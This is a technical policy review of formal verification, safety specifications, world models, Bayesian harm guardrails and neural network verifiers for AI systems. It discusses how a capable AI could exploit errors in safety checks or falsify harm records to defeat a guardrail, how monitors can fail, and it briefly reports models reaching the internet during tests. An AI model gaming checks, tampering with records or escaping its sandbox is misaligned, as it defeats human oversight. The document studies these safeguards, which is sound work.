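Software engineers have found such common causes in programs that separate teams wrote to do the same job, although they had hoped the teams' mistakes would rarely coincide. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of seven inputs in 10,000, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI safeguards may have even more in common than those programs, because a company can train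 its filters on similar data or build them from the same underlying model.

The attackers are another common cause. Suppose that 1% of attackers are skilled enough to beat each of two safeguards half the time, and that the rest never succeed. Each safeguard then fails against 0.5% of attackers. Multiplying the two rates suggests that one attacker in 40,000 will beat both, but the true figure is one in 400. This problem remains even if the safeguards are as different as a chat filter and a check on people who order DNA.

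Tests can reveal that safeguards often fail together, but they can't show that extremely rare failures are independent. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours, 1,000 times as often. Engineers who tested them for 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure.

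The FAA counts any set of failures that a manufacturer can't show to be independent as a single failure, which must not be able to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers therefore look for causes that could disable several systems at once, such as a fire, a lost power supply or an error in the original requirements. Under a similar rule for AI, three safeguards that shared an underlying model would count as one. If each failed one time in 1,000, a developer could claim a failure rate of one in 1,000 for the three together, but not one in a billion.

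Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, extend an argument by Littlewood and John Rushby to combine two safeguards without estimating how their failures are related. Engineers measure how often a complicated safeguard fails, then add one so simple that it may contain no faults. A disaster requires the complicated safeguard to fail and the simple one to contain a fault. Whether the simple one contains a fault does not vary from one use to the next, so engineers can multiply the two probabilities. If the complicated safeguard fails once in 10,000 uses and the simple one has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the risk is at most one in a million per use, even if a faulty simple safeguard would fail every time the complicated one did.

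The argument works better for a device that cuts off an AI agent's network connection than for a filter that has to judge what a request means, because such a filter relies on a neural network and nobody has good grounds to believe that a neural network is faultless. The 1% figure is also a judgement. Engineers can best justify it by proving that the device meets its specification, although the proof would not reveal a mistake in the specification itself.

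## Stating what must not happen and modelling the world in which it could

Tests can't show that catastrophic failures are rare enough, so an official who wants that assurance has to ask for a proof. Someone must first write a safety specification and, if the forbidden outcome lies outside the computer, a world model. The proof can draw only on what these contain, so if either is wrong, a developer can produce a valid proof for a system that is still dangerous.

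### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked, regardless of how feasible it is. Nobody knows how to write the highest-ranked ones.

| Level | What defines safe behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of a group of human judges |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect |
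| 3 | Formal rules that people write by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Formal rules in which neural networks decide what some of the terms refer to |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have checked |
| 6 | Formal rules that people write by hand, with great effort, for broad safety properties |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in every situation |

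One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. At level 1, a panel of biologists judges whether a sample of the orders the machine has accepted seem safe. This is weak because another panel might disagree, and the orders outside the sample go unchecked. A middling specification, at level 3, would forbid the machine to make any sequence on a list. A computer can apply that rule to every order in the same way, but the rule doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. At level 6, the specification would define every way a piece of DNA could injure people, and forbid them all.

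Level 4 would leave most of the original uncertainty in place, despite its appeal as a compromise. For example, the rule might be "never make a pathogen", with a neural network trained to recognise pathogens. An engineer could prove that the machine refuses every sequence the network classifies as a pathogen, but not that the network classifies sequences correctly.

### Why nobody can simply write "do no harm"

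Officials would most like to require that the AI not harm anyone. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of harm, but these definitions are hard to apply. A surgeon cuts people open but usually leaves them better off, so a definition has to compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. People also disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a true but cruel remark harms the person who hears it.

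Even with an agreed definition, harm often depends on facts the AI doesn't have. The advice "stop taking those tablets" could save a patient who is allergic to them and kill one who needs them for a heart condition. To check that advice, a verifier would need a model of the patient's body and of what she will do after reading it. A developer might instead forbid the AI to give advice it believes to be harmful, but then, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, the verifier needs a reliable way to extract the AI's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands its inner workings.

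Engineers usually fall back on a proxy, something that normally accompanies harm but is easier to measure. Proxies tend to become unreliable when somebody optimises against them, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Suppose an AI can choose among a million business plans, 1,000 of which are harmful, and a safety check catches 99% of the harmful ones. Ten harmful plans pass the check, along with the 999,000 harmless ones. A passing plan picked at random has about a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful. But suppose the ten harmful plans are also the most profitable, because skipping precautions saves money. An AI that looks for the most profitable passing plan will then choose a harmful one every time, even though the check is as accurate as before. A more capable AI would be better at finding the harmful plans that the check misses.

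If developers try to learn the specification from examples of human behaviour, even unlimited data may fit several different goals. A driver who never exceeds the speed limit might care about pedestrians or might fear speed cameras, and no amount of footage from roads with speed cameras would reveal which. An AI that learned the wrong motive would behave well until it reached a road without cameras.

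Engineers can make the task easier by specifying the behaviour of a whole system when they can't specify its parts. Nobody can define mathematically which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but "the car must not hit a pedestrian" is a fairly clear rule about positions and speeds. Engineers can also write a conservative rule, which forbids more than it needs to. For instance, a rule that an AI may not send anything over a network prevents it from attacking other computers, but also rules out many harmless uses.

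### Where each threat has a checkable boundary

Conservative rules work best where an attack has to pass through a point that a machine can check. For biological weapons, one such point is the DNA order, a string of letters that the supplier has in full before making anything. The supplier can check the order without knowing how the customer got the idea or how much an AI helped.

In cybersecurity, the boundary can lie inside the computer. A program has a definite area of memory and definite permissions, so engineers can state precisely that it must never write outside that area or open a network connection. OpenAI's models crossed a boundary of this kind when they got onto the internet during tests in July 2026, and people could identify the violation without knowing what the models were trying to do. But an agent that is allowed to send email can send a fraudulent one without exceeding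 its permissions.

For nuclear weapons, the clearest boundary is the launch itself, which could require authorisation from particular people. Tegmark and Omohundro want secure hardware to enforce such conditions, because an advanced AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail the military personnel who now carry out the rules. They also note that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American missiles was eight zeros. That system would have satisfied a rule that nobody can launch without the right code. Such a rule would also not prevent the danger that most worries nuclear experts, a properly authorised launch by a leader who has been given false information.

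A chat answer has no comparable boundary. A nurse and a terrorist might ask the same question about how a disease spreads and get the same answer. Any harm comes later and depends on what the reader does, so no rule about the text alone can separate the two cases. Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation in a 2024 critique of formal verification. The developer can't know whether someone will post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a friend, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

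Ammann, who now runs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, conceded in 2025 that the approach is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She also considers it a poor fit for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She sees better prospects in managing electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, where the science is well understood. This is a large concession for a policy aimed at frontier models, which most people use by chatting with them.

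### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models, on a separate scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | How the developer describes the world |
|---|---|
| 0 | No model, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the AI's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | An AI that generates models of cause and effect, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature |
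| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |

A neural network trained on flight recordings to predict a drone's path is a weak model, at level 1. It may be accurate in ordinary weather but give wrong predictions with high confidence the first time the drone flies in a storm. An epidemic model would reach level 3 if experts had checked every assumption in it, such as how many people each patient infects. They might still have got the numbers wrong, but other experts could see those numbers and object.

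Neither the weakest level, 0, nor the strongest, 5, has a world model. At level 0 the developer relies on unwritten assumptions, whereas a level 5 rule, like the one for the login program, needs no assumptions about the surroundings. Level 5 rules concern only inputs and outputs, so they can't directly forbid an epidemic.

An older objection applies to Level 4. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, who warned that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that present theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that the specification can require the AI to stay within those domains. The laws of physics are probably the smallest difficulty. Whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on the details of human cells, which scientists have to measure because, as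 Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can deduce them from physics alone.

One system can combine several levels. An engineer might model a robot's sensors rigorously and the people around it much more roughly.

### Models that err on the safe side

An imprecise world model can still support a proof if it is a sound over-approximation, meaning it includes everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that can't. If the system is safe in every case the model includes, it must also be safe in reality.

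Suppose a car's stopping distance depends on its tyres, its load and the state of the road, none of which the car can measure exactly. Engineers might establish only that the distance is always between 20 and 60 metres. A car that always keeps 60 metres clear ahead of it can stop in time, even though nobody has predicted where it will stop. If the engineers could establish only that the distance is between 20 metres and 5 kilometres, the model would still be sound, but the car could rarely drive because it would need 5 kilometres of clear road ahead.

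The same method can represent people. The model can allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to a certain speed, rather than predict what she will do, and the verifier then checks every possibility. This works because she can only walk so far in a second. No such limit applies to what the reader of a chat answer might do. If the model allows every reader every possible use of every answer, then almost any useful answer leads to harm in some case, and a system is provably safe only if it doesn't answer. When Ammann defended the approach, one critic asked how anybody would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Hatfield-Dodds, the software-testing expert, doubts that anyone can build both sound and useful models for this purpose.

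### The dispute over DNA synthesis

The sharpest argument about world models concerns machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro begin with a scenario where terrorists use advanced AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. They would require a proof at every stage. An AI that designs biological molecules would have to prove each design safe for humans, and a DNA synthesis machine would not make an order without a proof that it was safe, whereas ordinary screening lets an order through unless it finds a problem.

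In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that asking for such a proof amounts to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. The proof would also require quantum chemistry so far beyond the state of the art that he has trouble describing the gap.

Dickson tried to measure that gap. He argued that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the entire body over years of simulated time. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need the body's starting condition. When scientists at Google mapped one millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

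These objections are strong against a machine that must prove every order safe for humans, but they don't affect a narrower proposal from Dalrymple and colleagues for a machine that provably can't make certain specified pathogens. That proposal requires a list, a way of comparing sequences and a proof about the machine, but no simulation of the human body. But it covers only known dangers and whatever the comparison recognises as a match, and screening tools have already missed some sequences that AI had redesigned. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious AI that would verify for each sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. Dickson's objection still has force against that proposal.

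Ammann replied in 2025 that Dickson had demanded precision where a guarantee needs only soundness. Scientists would indeed need impossible amounts of data and computation to predict how many times an infected person will cough. But they could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and checking that no pair would let the virus in. That guarantee would hold whatever else happens in the body. Because the check is an over-approximation, it would wrongly reject some useful products, including certain gene therapies.

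If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells displayed 3,000 kinds on their surfaces (both illustrative round numbers), there would be 90,000 pairs of viral and human proteins to check, each within a tiny patch of cell membrane. Ammann imagined a larger system built on such checks, in which scientists would develop antibodies against each potentially dangerous protein and suppliers would refuse to make anything for which no antibody was possible. She acknowledged that all this is too hard at present.

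Her reply refutes the claim that any guarantee requires simulating a whole body, but it doesn't show that her own rule is feasible. The rule is sound only if the check never mistakes a dangerous pair for a harmless one, so a prediction that is usually right isn't enough. Surface proteins also vary from person to person. "Cannot enter a human cell" is narrower than "safe for humans" because it leaves out toxins, diseases of crops and animals, and DNA that someone inserts into cells by other means. An official could reasonably require the list-based guarantee soon and fund research on the broader one.

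### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a developer who proves an AI safe relative to a world model must still convince people that the model matches reality. In his view, the proof therefore moves the problem without solving it. He would rather people spent their time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

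Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This helps a regulator, who can hire a biologist to dispute a written assumption but not one implicit in a neural network. It can also be easier to check a model of the world than to understand the AI acting in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. This advantage is greatest in domains where people made the rules, such as software, and smallest in biology and politics.

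They also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is weaker, because an attacker has to understand only the part of the world that its own plan depends on, while a guarantee must cover every plan.

### How model errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much an imperfect world model weakens a guarantee. Suppose an engineer has proved that a system stays safe in the model for *n* steps, and the chance that the model is wrong at any step is at most ε. The probability that the system stays safe in the real world over those steps is then at least (1 − ε)^*n*.

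If ε is one in a million, the guarantee holds with about 99% confidence after 10,000 steps, 90% after 100,000 and 37% after a million. A system that takes one step a second reaches 10,000 steps in less than three hours and a million in under 12 days. These confidence levels are minimums, because many errors in the model would do no harm.

To keep 99% confidence for a whole year at that pace, ε would have to be about one in three billion. To establish that figure with 95% confidence by comparing the model's predictions with reality, the engineer would need more than nine billion steps without an error, which would take about 300 years. A proof therefore doesn't remove the need for evidence about rare events unless there is some other good reason to trust the model. The formula also treats ε as a fixed limit, but a capable AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept may favour those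 that exploit the model's errors. ε would then be much higher for the plans it proposes.

One remedy is to approve the system only for a short time. When the time runs out, it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Short periods are easier to verify, but they alone don't stop the risk from growing. A hundred consecutive approvals of 10,000 steps, each with 99% confidence, give the same 37% overall confidence as a single run of a million steps. The risk falls only if engineers use what they learn in each period to correct the model before the next.

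Another remedy is runtime monitoring, in which a separate program compares the model's predictions with what happens. If they diverge, the program turns the AI off or hands control to a simpler backup. Some systems can't safely stop at once. A driverless car, for example, would need a backup that could bring it safely to the side of the road. Ammann describes a version in which the verifier checks only that the backup could still keep the system safe by taking over within the next couple of steps. This is much easier than proving that the AI will be safe indefinitely.

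Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who really believed in the guarantee. That is a little unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. Monitoring is more seriously limited in preventing catastrophes, because it works only when an error becomes visible while there is still time to recover, as when a drone starts to drift off course. If a world model wrongly classifies a virus as harmless, the first sign of the error may be people falling ill, and no backup controller can recall the virus.

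### A bound on harm when nobody knows the right model

A developer could keep many world models instead of trusting one, and act cautiously until the evidence has ruled most of them out. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this idea to derive a mathematical bound on the probability of harm. When an AI proposes an action, a guardrail blocks it if the bound is too high.

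One way to explain the problem is to imagine a committee of wise people who have different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the member who is right may lose. If it adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the true probability can't be higher than the committee's estimate. But the committee would then do almost nothing, because some member can usually imagine a disaster. The remedy is to give each theory a weight and ignore the implausible ones. Under Bayes' rule, a theory's weight is proportional to its initial plausibility (its "prior") multiplied by how well it predicted the data so far.

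Suppose three theories remain, with these invented figures for one proposed action.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 8% | 30% | 0.024 |
| C | 2% | 90% | 0.018 |

Adding up the last column gives an average risk of about 4%. The guardrail in the simpler of the paper's two main results instead picks theory B, which has the largest number in that column, and treats the risk as 30%.

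This works because, with enough data, the true theory has the greatest weight. The theory that the guardrail picks has a product of weight and estimated harm at least as large as the true theory's. Since its weight is no greater, its estimate of harm must be at least as high as the true one. The theorem guarantees this after some finite amount of data but doesn't specify the amount. It also requires each observation to be an independent sample from the same unchanging source, which Bengio and colleagues call unrealistic.

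Their other main result drops that requirement. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and the bound holds as long as the true theory is in the set. For example, if the true theory had a prior of one in 1,000 and the developer wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below one in 20,000. With an α that small, the guardrail would keep all three theories in the table and use 90% as its estimate of the risk.

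Both results assume that the true theory is on the list, with a prior above zero. If nobody has thought of the way a catastrophe will happen, the bound doesn't protect against it. Even if the true theory is on the list, a developer usually can't know its prior, so can't be sure that α is small enough. The developer also needs data about what counts as harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

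The researchers tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The payouts depended on a hidden pattern, one of 1,024 possibilities, and an unusually large payout made the machine explode, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting. The guardrail rarely intervened when α was close to 1, and explosions were common. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the player was safe but earned little.

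Even a guardrail with access to the true pattern allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with up to a 10% risk of an explosion. If every action carried that risk, 93% of full-length games would end in an explosion. Limiting the risk of each action is therefore no substitute for limiting the total risk.

The experiment shows that the mathematics can work in a world with 1,024 theories, all of which are on the list, but real problems have vastly more. Bengio and colleagues say the open problems include computing the weights, finding the cautious theory quickly enough, and preventing the AI from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

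The data also cannot distinguish the theory "harm has occurred" from the theory "someone has recorded harm" as long as the records are accurate, because both make the same predictions. If an AI falsified the records, the data would start to favour the wrong theory. A sufficiently cautious guardrail would keep considering both theories until then, so it could block the first attempt at tampering, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm.

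### LawZero's attempt to build the predictor

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero aims to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, which estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

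A predictor used as a guardrail cannot be relied on if it has goals of its own that favour calling a dangerous action safe. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to bound the chance that training produces such a predictor. Their design converts most of the training text from "X is true" to "this person claimed X", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, so it does not directly favour predictors that manipulate people.

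Under their theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. Before training, one groups all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

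Those two figures are invented, and the paper doesn't measure the real ones. It argues that *R* is tiny because a predictor could cause serious harm only by giving many coordinated false answers, and few predictors would do that by accident. It also argues that *C* is probably small because nothing in the training directly rewards harm. Both arguments are plausible, but a sceptic who believes that training tends to produce hidden goals can reply that *C* is large.

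The guarantee is also narrower than the 2024 bound, which applied to the probability of harm under the true theory. The new theorem measures harm by the best estimate an ideal reasoner could make from the available data, so it doesn't cover dangers the data fail to reveal. It also excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, so a developer could not use it to prove that a chat model will never help a terrorist. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

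Bengio now believes that the same predictor could become the basis of a capable agent without losing its guarantees. Critics doubt that the method will work this well in practice, and worry that frontier models are improving so fast that it will arrive too late to matter. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the method's assumptions, and announced in July that it will use computing resources donated by Nvidia to train and evaluate the main components at scale (LawZero, 2026). A regulator can't calculate a number from the formula until someone can estimate *C* and *R* for a real predictor.

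## Proving properties of the AI model itself

Once someone has written a safety specification and, where necessary, a world model, a verifier must show that the AI satisfies the specification. Engineers can already do this automatically for small neural networks that do narrow tasks, sometimes in a few seconds. Nobody can do it for a frontier model, and more computing power alone would not change that.

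### From no guarantee to a readable proof

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the guarantee they produce.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, which lets people compare systems |
| 3 | Test templates that a computer fills in at random |
| 4 | An automated attacker that adapts its inputs to the system's responses |
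| 5 | An automated attacker that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | A search like level 6 that starts where trouble seems most likely |
| 8 | A search like level 7, with a formula for how much it has not yet covered |
| 9 | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | A level 9 proof that is short enough for people to read and check |

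Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Developers of frontier models work mostly at levels 1 to 5, using standard tests and attacks by hired people and automated tools.

Level 6 may be little improvement on level 5 in practice. Suppose a model reads prompts of only ten tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10^47 such prompts, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 3 × 10^30 years to try them all. A promise that the search will eventually be complete doesn't help an official who has to decide next month, so level 8 requires a formula for what remains.

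The difference between levels 9 and 10 matters less when the guarantee is a formal proof, because people only need to understand the short program that checks the proof.

### How a verifier covers every input at once

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. The most common kind, called a ReLU neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise. A tester runs the network on one input at a time, whereas a verifier starts with a range of inputs and calculates limits on the possible outputs.

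A tiny network shows how this works. It controls how hard a robot brakes when the robot strays from its path. Its only input, *x*, is the distance from the path in metres, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). It has two neurons:

- *A* is *x* if *x* is positive, and otherwise zero.
- *B* is −*x* if *x* is negative, and otherwise zero.

The braking force is *y* = 2*A* + 3*B*, and the safety rule is that *y* must never exceed 4.

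The verifier first bounds each neuron. Neither *A* nor *B* can exceed 1, so *y* can't exceed 2 + 3 = 5. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove that *y* stays within the limit of 4. It is too loose because it allows *A* and *B* to be 1 at the same time, which would require the robot to be both left and right of its path.

The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is zero or more, *B* is zero and *y* = 2*x*, which is at most 2. If *x* is zero or less, *A* is zero and *y* = −3*x*, which is at most 3. Every input belongs to one of these cases, which proves that the braking force never exceeds 3. If the limit had been 2.5, the verifier would have found a counterexample at *x* = −1, where the force is 3.

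Tighter bounds can make a split unnecessary. When *x* is between −1 and 1, the graph of *A* never rises above the straight line (*x* + 1)/2, and the graph of *B* never rises above the line (1 − *x*)/2. Putting these lines into the formula gives *y* ≤ 2.5 − 0.5*x*, which is at most 3. The lines give a tighter limit than the separate limits did because they reflect that both neurons depend on the same *x*. In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the true graphs add up from layer to layer, so the best verifiers combine straight-line bounds with splitting.

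Splitting makes verification computationally demanding. Each neuron that the bounds leave undecided can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could produce 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Verifiers can finish only because good bounds usually let them settle huge groups of cases at once.

### What the 2026 competition achieved

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and scores nothing if it runs out of time.

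The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool that calculates bounds but never splits found only 544 proofs. The table shows the winner's results on six of the 24 sets of tasks.

| What the network does | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Not correctly settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
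| Advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifies images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifies photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft networks show how much the tools have improved. When researchers first verified them, some properties took days to check and the checks on others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task. The tasks also involve real safety properties, which connect ranges of aircraft positions and speeds with the advice the network gives.

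VGG-16 was the largest network, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties. But each proof shows only that the network's label for one photograph stays the same when certain pixels change within set limits. Some properties allow a single pixel to change, and others allow changes to all 150,528 values in the image. None of the proofs shows that the network labels any other photograph correctly.

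The two small transformers in the competition are more relevant to frontier models, because large language models are transformers too. They have only two and three layers, and their makers simplified them to make verification easier. The property allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. The winner still proved only 123 of 200 cases, although this understates its ability because the makers had left out the images that were easiest to verify.

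Transformers are hard to verify partly because each layer performs many multiplications in which both numbers depend on the input. For example, if *x* lies between −1 and 1, then *x* times *x* lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that treats the two factors as independent calculates a range of −1 to 1, which is twice as wide.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network trained this way labelled 84% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% kept their correct label when each pixel changed by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks label well over 95% of the same photographs correctly. A company probably could not sell a general-purpose model that lost a similar amount of accuracy.

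### Whether to trust the verifier

A mistake in a verifier can lead it to report that an unsafe network has been proved safe. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, on a set of tasks in which its own team had hidden counterexamples to catch these errors. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. Those proofs may have been correct, but a false one would be hard to expose because the makers of the tasks had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tasks.

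The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers in the main track and solved 3,108 tasks. Its two developers had Claude write it over two months. AI can therefore already build a verifier almost as good as the best one, but a regulator would want a way to check the verifier's results without trusting the AI that wrote it.

A formal proof that a small independent program can check, like the one for the login program, would meet this need. The competition requires a tool to supply evidence when it reports a counterexample, but not when it reports that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. A regulator should require them sooner, since a company that wants to release a product has more reason to overlook an error than a competitor who loses 150 points for it.

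Rounding is another source of error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, but many verifiers treat them as exact. Small rounding errors don't matter when the proof leaves a large enough margin. The braking network's output never exceeds 3 and its limit is 4, so an error in the tenth decimal place can't push it over. For proofs like this, Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in *Formal Verification is Overrated* by saying that treating numbers as exact makes the conclusions "completely irrelevant". But the competition's judges had to write special rules for counterexamples that break a property by less than 0.0001, because different programs can give different answers about whether they break it.

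### From images to language

By 2025, developers had published open-weight models with a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The difference in what must be proved matters even more than the difference in size. A typical proof about an image covers only that image and small changes to it, while an official worried about biological weapons needs a guarantee that covers every prompt, including those attackers have not yet invented.

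The competition's sentence classifiers come closest to this. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A larger language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. To create each task, researchers reworded a sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting lists. The verifier had to show that the network gives the right label everywhere in the box.

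The winner settled all 1,080 tasks, but found counterexamples in 61% of them. Some of these may be lists of numbers that no real sentence would produce. A proof doesn't cover the larger model that converts sentences into numbers, and a new rewording could fall outside the box that the proof covers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a complete language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The method checks whether slightly shifting the numbers that represent a text could change GPT-2's choice of next token. It estimates the effect of a shift and adds a margin for error in the estimate.

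With a margin of 1.5 times the estimated error, the method certified 54% of texts at one very small distance, but some certificates at that margin were wrong. Raising the margin to 2 times removed all the known errors but reduced the share of certified texts to 40%.

These certificates are weaker than proofs, because a proof would derive a sufficient margin mathematically instead of finding one that worked on examples. With the larger margin, 450 checks of GPT-2 and a smaller model produced no known errors, but they used only 150 different texts, each at three distances. Even if the texts were a random sample and the search for errors missed nothing, the true error rate could be as high as 2%.

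The certificates also cover very little. A shift this small probably doesn't turn a text into any other real text, so certifying one prompt is no evidence about a rewording of it. And each certificate covers the choice of a single token, whereas a 500-token reply requires 500 choices, each of which depends on the ones before.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Engineers usually prove things about a large system one piece at a time. They might prove that a car's sensor reports an obstacle in time, and separately that the brakes respond to the report. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this is hard with AI because many of its components have no formal specification. For example, nobody has specified what the middle layers of a language model are supposed to do.

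Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained network works by studying its internal calculations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs about the performance of single-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a list.

Running such a model on every possible list would prove how accurate it is. If the model reads four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million lists, which a computer can manage. With ten numbers there are about 10^18, too many to test in practice. An explanation of how the model works can reduce the computation needed. Suppose researchers believe that the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it to the output. They can check from the weights how strongly the model attends to larger numbers and how reliably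 it copies each one, then calculate the lowest accuracy consistent with these facts.

A verifier of this kind takes the model's weights and the explanation, and returns a proven lower bound on the model's accuracy. A bad explanation can't push this bound above the true accuracy, but it can make the bound less useful, such as 20% for a model that is 99% accurate. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. They also found preliminary evidence that understanding a model makes the proofs shorter.

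But they could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and small unexplained errors accumulated. Every explanation leaves out some details of the weights, and a proof has to assume that all of these push the answer in the worst direction. Suppose a calculation has a million unexplained details, each of which could shift the result by one unit either way. If the shifts are independent and random, they will typically total about 1,000 units, but the proof must allow for a million. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might use the typical error instead of the worst case, which would make the method easier to apply to larger models but would no longer give a proof.

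The guarantee is about average accuracy, so it would be poorly suited to preventing catastrophes even if it worked on frontier models. A proof of 95% accuracy on 17 million lists allows the model to fail on more than 800,000 of them, and an attacker needs to find only one of those failures. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge how good an explanation is. That may turn out to be their most practical use.

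### Guarantees from random samples

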